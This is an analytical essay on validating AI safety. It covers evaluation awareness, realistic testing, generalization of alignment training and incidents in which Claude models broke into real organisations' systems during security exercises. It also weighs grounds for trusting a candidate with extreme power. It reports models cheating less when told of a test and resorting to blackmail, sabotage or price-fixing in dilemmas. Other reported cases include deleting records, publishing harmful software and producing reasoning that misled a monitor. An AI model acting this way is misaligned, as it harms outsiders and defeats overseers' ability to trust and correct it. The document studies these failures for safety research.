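Researchers can measure the effect by telling a model that it is in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task that offered a dishonest shortcut. (Fable and Mythos are the same Claude model with stricter and looser safeguards.)

| Model | Took the shortcut | Took it when told of a test |
|---|---|---|
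| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model was about a fifth as likely to cheat when told it was being tested, while the older model's cheating rate hardly changed. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on one task. The 34 percent rate also comes from a test, so nobody knows which of the two rates is closer to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

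On peralice's wider set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, and the next most honest model, Opus 5.5, about 30 percent. But Fable 5.2 also exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap, and peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. A model that had learned to avoid traps without becoming more honest would produce this pattern, although one ordinary task is weak evidence that this happened.

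Recognising a test can distort measurements of a model's ability too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test of web research it was taking and obtained the protected answers. This makes the model look better at web research than it is, which is the safer error when a developer is arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

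### Making tests more realistic

Developers have tried to make tests harder for models to recognise by making them more like real use. Anthropic's Petri is a free tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays every role except that of the model being tested. Other models then judge the transcript. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers rewrote the scenario instructions by hand and added a filter that makes the auditor redo any implausible move before the tested model sees it. They tried these changes on ten models, with two auditors and three judges.

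Among Claude models, the rewriting alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7 percent, the filter alone by 37.2 percent, and both together by 47.3 percent. These reductions are relative, so if a model had noticed the test in 40 of 100 conversations, a 47.3 percent reduction would still leave about 21.

The researchers based these changes on what models wrote about being tested. They expect that models also became less likely to recognize tests without mentioning it, but have no firm evidence of how much. Most models misbehaved about as often as before. This could mean that recognizing tests had not been affecting their behaviour much, or that they still recognized many of the tests without mentioning it.

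Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the more realistic scenarios. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave, because it now came later and among more mundane material. More realism can therefore make a test less informative, since the test doesn't show what a model would do if it noticed the opportunity. The researchers also had to keep some unrealistic features, because those were what the scenario was meant to test.

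### Answers and actions

In many safety tests, the model only reads a description of a situation and states what is right or what it would do. In one item from TrustLLM, a widely cited set of such tests, the model is a babysitter and must choose between exposing a child to something lethal and keeping the child safe.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that good answers to such questions may be poor evidence of how an AI agent will behave. An agent is a model inside a *scaffold*, software that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. Anyone who judges agents by a model's answers has to show that those answers match what the same model does inside a scaffold.

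Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that a model's answers to questions about hypothetical situations predict how it would act as an agent, because an agent gets different information, has far more options, receives feedback from its surroundings and processes information differently. They imagine a question that tells a model it will be replaced tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent might learn of its replacement from one email among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Nobody would point out that it could copy itself, or that this was a moral choice.

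The two researchers cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents, without anyone tricking them. In another study, standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agent tasks. They also note that meaningless changes in wording can change a model's answers. If a model gives different answers about what it would do in the same situation, at least one of them wrongly predicts its conduct.

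Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary and regard the question as open. Questionnaires might still rank models correctly, if the models that give the worst answers also behave worst as agents. To find out, researchers would have to compare models' answers with their conduct. Anthropic reports one case in which the two differed. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices, a practice it had described as unethical.

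Testing the agent itself is better, but customers can put a model into scaffolds that its developer has never seen. Even a developer that tests its own agents carefully therefore has to assume that the results apply to the agents its customers build.

### How far training carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22 percent of runs on average. They then compared the effects of further training on various kinds of text, some much closer to the test than others. They measured the amount of text in tokens (words or parts of words).

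| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehavior in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the training texts that worked best, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. The model had no decision to make, so these texts were much less like the test than the others were. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act), the rate rose back to 19 percent.

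Training on cases like the test reduced misbehavior on the test but not on separate automated audits of a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on such an audit. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider training on near-copies of a test risky, because it can hide misbehavior without reducing it much elsewhere.

Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test. Both models had blackmail rates at or near zero. However, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, a difference that the blackmail scores did not show.

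Evidence is mixed on how well other kinds of training carry over. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about AI systems behaving well, cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 percent. In related experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is less encouraging. A model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after later training in reasoning and did not extend to more realistic chat and agent tests. Training on documents about well-behaved AI made no substantial difference on those tests either. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so both results may be right, but a developer can't yet tell in advance which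 to expect.

Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning (the later training meant to give them good values) can adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. So a developer can't infer a model's values from the good behavior rewarded in training, much as the committee couldn't tell from its records which of two curves described conduct at higher levels of power.

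In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The success of the advice training, which surprised Kutasov and colleagues, is compatible with this. They don't fully understand why some of their methods work, which limits how well they can predict those methods' effects in new settings.

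### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organizations' systems during security exercises. Each exercise required the model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs. It disclosed a fourth in September and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding any others as severe.

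Test designers usually try to make a simulation look real, but here the models had been told the situation was simulated when, by accident, it was real. The four models behaved differently.

- Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
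- An internal research model stopped when it realized that its target was real. When researchers reran it from that point, it backed off only about one time in 20, so the good outcome may have been luck.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon a task that had become impossible, but another fault prevented it. It then broke into an outsider's machine.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the grounds that the models believed, arguably with reason, that nothing was real. It revised this view in September after further experiments, concluding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing. It also concluded that it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. A developer may therefore observe an outcome and not know at first what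 it shows about the model.

The experiments with Mythos 5 suggest that its mistaken belief was only part of the cause. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of them to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this of only 1 percent. In other experiments, the researchers restarted the model from a point just before it committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went on acting outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent.

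Mythos 5 gave up its original plan when a message stated unambiguously that it had reached a real system, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. Opus 4.7 responded more to a lack of permission than to signs that its target was real. It acted against the company in 69 percent of reruns, compared with 67 percent when it saw further evidence that the company was real and 23 percent when a notice said access was forbidden. An explicit message from its operator reduced this to zero. So clear instructions work, but someone has to know they are needed, and at the time nobody at Anthropic knew that the models were online.

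Mythos 5 also answered differently depending on who would see its answer. When researchers interrupted it to ask whether it might be causing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13 percent of the time. That rose to 27 percent when they told it that its operators would not read the answer. Its written reasoning would also have misled an automated monitor, which in a later trial flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not.

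In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately left internet access on while testing Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations.

### What the tests had missed

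Anthropic's audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. None of the company's tests had used a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting clues about whether it was real.

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with extra training environments that teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model for accepting failure. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the extra training a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a copy of the half-trained model more training of this kind. That copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where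 lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. These failures did not occur at random. If they had, testers would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with similar conditions, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, although the simulation actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rate. A few dozen tests under those conditions would have revealed a problem that tens of thousands of other tests could miss.

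Newer models did better in this simulation. Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, and they did so only after stating that the situation was simulated. They were right, so the results don't show how they would act if they mistook a real situation for a simulation. The scores also don't closely match the real incidents. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four separate runs, scored 22 percent, lower than either of the newer models. Anthropic has reservations about how precisely these tests rank models.

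In another of the new simulations, Anthropic recreated a simplified version of an attack that OpenAI had disclosed in July. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the eight released Claude models carried out the simulated attack, but a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38 percent of runs. This is evidence that the test can pick out a faulty model, at least when researchers already know how to create the fault.

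The incidents also make it harder to correct a test score for evaluation awareness. Fable 5.2 cheated less when peralice told it that it was in a test, while Mythos 5 used the idea that it was in a simulation to justify doing harm. A developer therefore can't assume that models always behave better when they think they are being tested, and can't simply lower their scores to compensate.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

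Tests can still lead a developer to hold a model back. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

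A bad test result can justify such a decision even if nobody has validated the test against real use, because a model that deceives people in a test has shown that it sometimes deceives people. But OpenAI cannot learn from this decision whether its standard was too strict or too lenient, because nobody will see how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved with the public. A judge who detains a defendant likewise never sees what the defendant would have done if released.

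### How much capability and access the evidence covers

Researchers have measured evaluation awareness in some of the strongest models released by November 2026, but those models are still limited. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged the model well below the company's researchers and engineers at AI research and development. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

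The evidence about training comes from weaker models. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, both from 2025. Anthropic has applied their methods to every model released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but the researchers have no systematic evidence of how well the methods work as models become more capable. The newest models in Petri 2.0's published comparison, such as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, are also about a year old.

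Only the security incidents harmed real outsiders, and the models involved had modest access. In the four incidents Anthropic analyzed, each model worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no sign that any of these models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other systems or tried to hide what it had done. This is some reassurance about their motives, but none of them had a chance to take power that people could not take back. The repository removed Mythos 5's harmful software within an hour, and Anthropic could stop its security exercises on the day it found signs that models had been online.

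## Grounds for trust short of validation

People often have good reason to trust what nobody has validated. Carlsmith gives the examples of the moon landing and a friend who has never had the chance to kill him. The committee can ask what supports trust in each case and how much of that support it could find for its volunteer.

### A friend and a moon landing

Before astronauts landed on the moon in 1969, seven unmanned Surveyor probes had attempted a landing and five had succeeded. Other crews had orbited the moon, and Apollo 10 had flown its lander to within about 15 kilometers of the surface. A failure on any of these flights would have been a serious setback, but engineers could have learned from it. According to *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, people usually get such things right the first time by working in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough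 to teach them what they need.

We trust a friend not to kill us because we have known them for a long time and know roughly what leads people to kill. That trust also depends on the friend staying the same person when the opportunity comes. Carlsmith compares giving an extremely nice person the chance to kill you and steal your money with giving that person an intelligence-enhancing drug first, and then the chance. He thinks an increase in ability is likely to change a mind more deeply and less predictably than a new option does. The committee is offering its volunteer the drug and the opportunity together. It would have better grounds for trust if it first ran one copy of her at normal speed, without any power, and studied that copy for some years.

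Tests in similar conditions can also justify trust in conditions nobody has tested. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that has learned not to press a tempting button, but has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins football team. If it also leaves the button alone when it first meets fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills, its developers can be fairly sure it will do the same with Dolphins fans. But he doubts that the changes developers can study safely resemble the change to having dangerous options that closely. He expects the same difficulty with a person who receives the power to take over the world. Even if she were sincere, the power could corrupt her, or long reflection could lead her to strange new values.

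The committee has some of this support. It knows a good deal about how people respond to flattery, impunity and large budgets, much as engineers knew their engines and landing gear. But it has no theory that predicts how people respond to these in combination, and no test as close to the real event as an unmanned landing. What it knows may be enough to think the volunteer would probably use the power well, but it is much harder to see how it could justify 99 percent confidence.

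### Starting small

*Starting Small and Commitment*, by the economist Joel Watson, shows that two partners who would both benefit from lasting cooperation can achieve it by starting with low stakes and raising them as trust grows. This works no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at first.

*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) applies the idea to a manager who decides in each period how much responsibility to give an employee. If the employee cooperates, both gain in proportion to that responsibility. If he betrays the manager, he gains once, the manager loses, and the relationship ends. Only the employee knows how much he would gain from betrayal.

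An employee who intends to betray the manager at some point can do it now or wait for the next, higher level of responsibility. He will do it now only if the next level is less than 1/δ times the present one, where δ is his discount factor. (The exact limit is slightly lower because he also earns something while he waits.) If he values next year's gains at 90 percent of this year's, his responsibility can grow by at most 11 percent a year before he prefers to wait. At that rate, eight tenfold increases would take about 175 years. If his responsibility were to grow tenfold in a single year, he would betray the manager now only if he valued next year's gains at less than a tenth of this year's.

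Slow growth makes early betrayal possible but doesn't guarantee it. In two of Hua and Watson's numerical examples, the level reaches its maximum in period 30. Every employee of the bad type betrays the manager in the first period in one example, while none does until the level reaches its maximum in the other. Both outcomes are consistent with rational behavior, because the level rises just fast enough to leave some employees indifferent between betraying now and later.

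Laboratory evidence also supports modest increases. In *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018), pairs of students played a game twice. In each round, each student could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. Pairs earned most when they saved about 60 percent of the total stakes for the second round, which made it one and a half times as large as the first. According to the theory behind the experiment, saving more for the second round makes cooperation in the first a poorer predictor of cooperation in the second, because more of the selfish players cooperate at first to profit later.

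If the stakes rise slowly, these results help with premise 6, that candidates may behave well in order to be chosen. But Hua and Watson define a good employee as one for whom the continuing relationship is worth more than betrayal. This definition is narrower than trustworthiness, and it depends on the manager's ability to end the relationship. Someone with extreme power could betray the grantor and keep everything. The manager in the model also notices every betrayal and can lose only a limited amount.

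### Eight tenfold steps

Engineers extend trust in a similar way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of aircraft. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million. No regulator could demand evidence for all of those flights in advance. Regulators need enough confidence for the first six months with a small fleet, and those months then provide evidence for the next six with a larger fleet. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a method for expanding a new system's use in this way while keeping the risk acceptable throughout.

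An aircraft's thousandth flight is much like its first, but each increase in someone's power changes the conditions they act under. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much evidence survives a change in conditions for self-driving cars. In its example, 1,000 situations handled without failure in the old conditions count for about as much as 120 in the new ones. This figure assumes that the evaluator starts out quite confident that the new conditions are no worse. That is reasonable in the example because the car would meet difficult situations less often (9 percent of the time, down from 14), but a grantor who raises someone's power has reason to expect harder conditions.

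Eight tenfold steps lead from power over 80 people to power over eight billion, roughly everyone alive. Suppose that each step carries a 5 percent chance that the candidate's conduct gets worse without the grantor noticing. If the steps are independent, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, the grantor would have to reduce the risk at each step to about 0.13 percent. By the zero-failure bound, showing that the risk is this low would take about 2,400 cases with no failures at each step.

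The 5 percent is only an assumption, and the evidence from small stakes is mixed. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) examined a television game show in which contestants could cooperate or try to take all the money. Almost half cooperated, and that share hardly changed as the prize rose from $200 to more than $10,000. But the student leaders in Switzerland became much more likely to harm others when they had three followers instead of one. The steps may also not be independent. If one weakness in the candidate decided what happened at all eight, the total risk could be as low as 5 percent.

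If the grantor watches the first seven steps closely enough to notice every change and take the power back in time, the total risk falls from 34 to 5 percent. The remaining risk all comes from the eighth step. Watching that step equally closely doesn't reduce it, because by then nobody can act on what they see.

The last step differs from the others even if power grows smoothly. Imagine a ruler whom parliament can remove as long as most soldiers obey it, and suppose that another 1% of soldiers switch their loyalty to her each year, so that her power grows steadily. Until she has half the army, parliament can replace her after a year of abuse. After that, parliament can't remove her, and the country depends on her goodwill. An untrustworthy ruler waiting for her chance has reason to behave well until then, so her earlier good conduct is least informative about how she will act once she can't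 be removed. Parliament may not know when she reaches that point, since soldiers don't announce whom they would obey.

### Keeping the grant revocable

A grantor could stop before the last step and keep the ability to take the power back. This addresses premise 7, that the first failure may be irreversible. Failures become survivable, so outcomes accumulate, and later grantors can use those outcomes to validate their predictors at that level of power. A grantor also needs less confidence at the start. If it can stop any abuse early enough that the loss is no larger than the possible gain, a probability of trustworthiness above 50 percent is enough.

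A revocable grant also lets people learn from near misses. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends releasing cars on a small scale once developers expect them to be safe enough, and investigating every near miss. If near misses are much more common than crashes, developers can gain confidence in the cars before many people get hurt. For someone in office, a near miss might be an attempt to delay an audit or a request for an exception to a spending rule.

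But power that others can take back is not extreme power. However many people use revocable power well, their conduct does not affect premise 5, because others could still stop them. Revocability is therefore most useful to a grantor who can get most of the benefit without making the power irrevocable. For instance, a committee that wants the volunteer to speed up medical research may not need to let her control the computers she runs on.

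The power also has to stay revocable in practice. According to figures in the University of Virginia study of term limits, roughly two in nine elected presidents kept power they were legally required to give up. The volunteer's committee would find it even harder to revoke her power if she thought much faster than its members. At a thousand times their speed, she would have the equivalent of about 19 years to think between weekly meetings.

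### Inspecting causes

Inspecting the cause of a candidate's trustworthiness would weaken premise 1. It would also weaken premise 6 if the candidate couldn't fake the cause. For AI systems, the main tool for this inspection is interpretability.

In one such technique, *representation engineering*, researchers show a model many examples of a concept such as honesty and look for the pattern of internal activity that goes with it. They can then read, strengthen or suppress that pattern. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, expect the technique to keep working as models become more capable. But they say it could fail if a model becomes deceptive early in its training and learns to fool the technique, or if developers use the technique during training, which may teach the model to deceive them better.

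Carlsmith thinks current interpretability methods are far from giving developers the exhaustive understanding they would need to be sure they had missed nothing, although AI systems could do much of the work of improving these methods. He still considers interpretability useful. For example, researchers might be able to edit a model's internals so that it believes it has an opportunity to seize power when it doesn't. This could be easier than building a convincing fake world around the model, but he doesn't think developers can count on it.

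Such an instrument needs validating, as a brain scan does. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden bad motive and check whether the instrument finds it, a test nobody could run on a brain scanner. But a planted motive may look different inside the model from one that arose by itself. To learn whether the instrument detects models that would abuse extreme power, researchers would need some models that had abused it, as premise 2 requires.

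A developer can also make a good instrument unreliable. If the developer retrains a model every time the instrument detects scheming, it may end up with a model that schemes undetectably. Carlsmith thinks this happens much faster when developers train the model directly against the instrument than when they use the instrument only to check the result.

Doubt about the theory behind an inspection limits how reassuring its result can be. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose safety assessments proved badly wrong. Strigini (2025) gave a numerical example in a workshop talk. Suppose engineers have an argument that a system fails once in ten million missions, but there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is mistaken and the true rate is one in a hundred. They should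 then expect a failure rate of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it due to the chance that the argument is mistaken.

Suppose an inspection finds no sign that the volunteer would abuse power, and the committee is 90 percent sure of the theory behind the inspection. If the theory is right, the risk is negligible. If it is wrong, the committee is back to its earlier estimate, so a committee that started with even odds would still face a 5 percent risk overall. Strigini suggests looking for further evidence that would limit the risk even if the main argument failed. If the volunteer's record and references alone justified 90 percent confidence that the volunteer would not abuse power, the risk would fall to 1 percent.

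### Candidates that ask for help

A candidate that recognized unfamiliar conditions and asked for help would not need to know how to behave in them. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut proposes training AI agents to do this, or to hold back if no help is available.

In one of the experiments behind this agenda, an agent had to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it about 95 percent of the time. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Its training had never distinguished getting the coin from reaching the wall. Similarly, if a hospital director's career has always benefited when her patients did, her record cannot show which of the two she was pursuing.

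The researchers then let the agent hand control to a mentor who knew the goal. Even the best methods for deciding when to ask for help were only moderately successful, and some sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar conditions did no better than asking at random. Language models were easier to make cautious. When twelve models were told to quit if they could not rule out harm, their average safety score across 144 simulated tasks rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while their helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Plaut acknowledges that the improvement may have come from the reminder to be careful rather than from quitting itself.

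Plaut also gives a simple example of an irreversible choice, in which an agent must take one of two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to none, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Trial and error can't help, because the first mistake is permanent. But Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent that can ask a mentor for help can do almost as well as the mentor over time while asking less and less often. The proof assumes the agent can measure exactly how similar each new situation is to earlier ones.

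This weakens premise 5, because the candidate would only have to recognize that conditions had changed. But nobody has held extreme power, so she would have no experienced mentor to ask. If nearly every decision were unfamiliar, she would also have to ask about nearly all of them, and whoever answered would hold the real power. The method does not weaken premise 6. Plaut writes that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking for help, and intends the method for training agents, not for catching bad ones.

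### Several checks at once

If no single check is good enough, a grantor can combine several. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes this for early AI systems that match human experts in at least some important fields. Developers would set up about half a dozen largely independent ways to detect misalignment, such as inspecting the model's internals, trying to provoke bad behavior, and monitoring the model after release. When a check found a problem, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again.

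Under the proposal, developers would largely forgo highly confident arguments for safety, because they are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time. By the proposal's own account, each retraining also favors models that slip past the checks. Developers might be able to repeat the cycle thousands of times with excellent versions of every check, but a handful of repetitions could be too many with only two or three checks and bad luck. Anthropic suggests having researchers build deliberately misaligned models and try to get them through. Success would show that the checks are inadequate, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. The proposal's main assumptions will probably start to fail once systems reason much better than people.

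Additional checks add less assurance when they tend to fail together. Dung and Mai examined seven methods of making AI systems safe and seven conditions that could defeat them, and found that the methods in common use today share almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven could fail if a model generalized from its training in a dangerous way. They call the analysis exploratory, and it covers training safe models more than checking them, but checks can share weaknesses too. For example, Anthropic's pre-release audits of Mythos 5 all missed the recklessness that the security incidents revealed.

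Suppose a candidate has to pass six checks, each of which misses 10 percent of untrustworthy candidates. If the checks fail independently, one untrustworthy candidate in a million passes all six. If there is also a 5 percent chance that a shared blind spot makes all six fail, about 5 percent pass, and a seventh check with the same blind spot would make almost no difference. Using several checks makes it harder for a candidate to pass by pretending, but measuring the shared blind spot still requires evidence of how candidates behaved after they were given power.

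### When the risk is small enough

The committee can restate its expected-value rule in terms of *a*, the chance that the candidate will abuse the power. With *G* as the gain from a trustworthy holder and *L* as the loss from an untrustworthy one, it should make the grant only if

*a* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If the loss is 99 times the gain, the limit is 1 percent. The table compares this limit with what each kind of evidence could show under the assumptions used so far. The committee starts with even odds for the inspection and the six checks.

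| Evidence | Chance of abuse | What would bring it to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten comparable holders, none abusive | up to 26% | 299 such holders |
| Eight steps, 5% risk of an unseen change at each | 34% | 0.13% risk at each step |
| The same, with every change in the first seven steps caught | 5% | 1% risk at the last step |
| A clean inspection, with 90% confidence in the theory | 5% | 98% confidence in the theory |
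| Six checks passed, with a 5% shared blind spot | 4.8% | a 1% shared blind spot |

None of these is as low as 1 percent, but several are close enough that higher initial confidence would change the decision. If the committee was 90 percent sure of the volunteer before the six checks, her risk after passing them would be about 0.6 percent, and the committee should make the grant. So the decision can depend on the initial confidence and the size of the blind spot. Showing by the zero-failure bound that the blind spot was no larger than 5 percent would require 59 people who had abused such power, all of whom the checks had caught beforehand. The initial confidence is based on how people behave with much less power.

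The calculation also assumes that if the committee refuses, nobody gets the power. Suppose there is a chance *s* that someone else will then take it, and a chance *r* that this person would abuse it. With *L* = 99*G*, the limit on *a* becomes (1 − *s*) × 1% + *sr*. If *s* is 10 percent and *r* is 50 percent, the limit rises from 1 percent to 5.9 percent. Three of the five rows in the table would then justify the grant.

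This argument for accepting an imperfect candidate is serious but dangerous. The committee has no validated way to judge its rivals either, and a volunteer who wants the power has an incentive to exaggerate how bad they are. If two committees reason this way about each other, each will accept a riskier candidate because the other might, which gives both more reason to be afraid. A committee can also try to reduce the chance that anyone else gets the power. If it can cut that chance from one in ten to one in a hundred, the limit falls back to about 1.5 percent.
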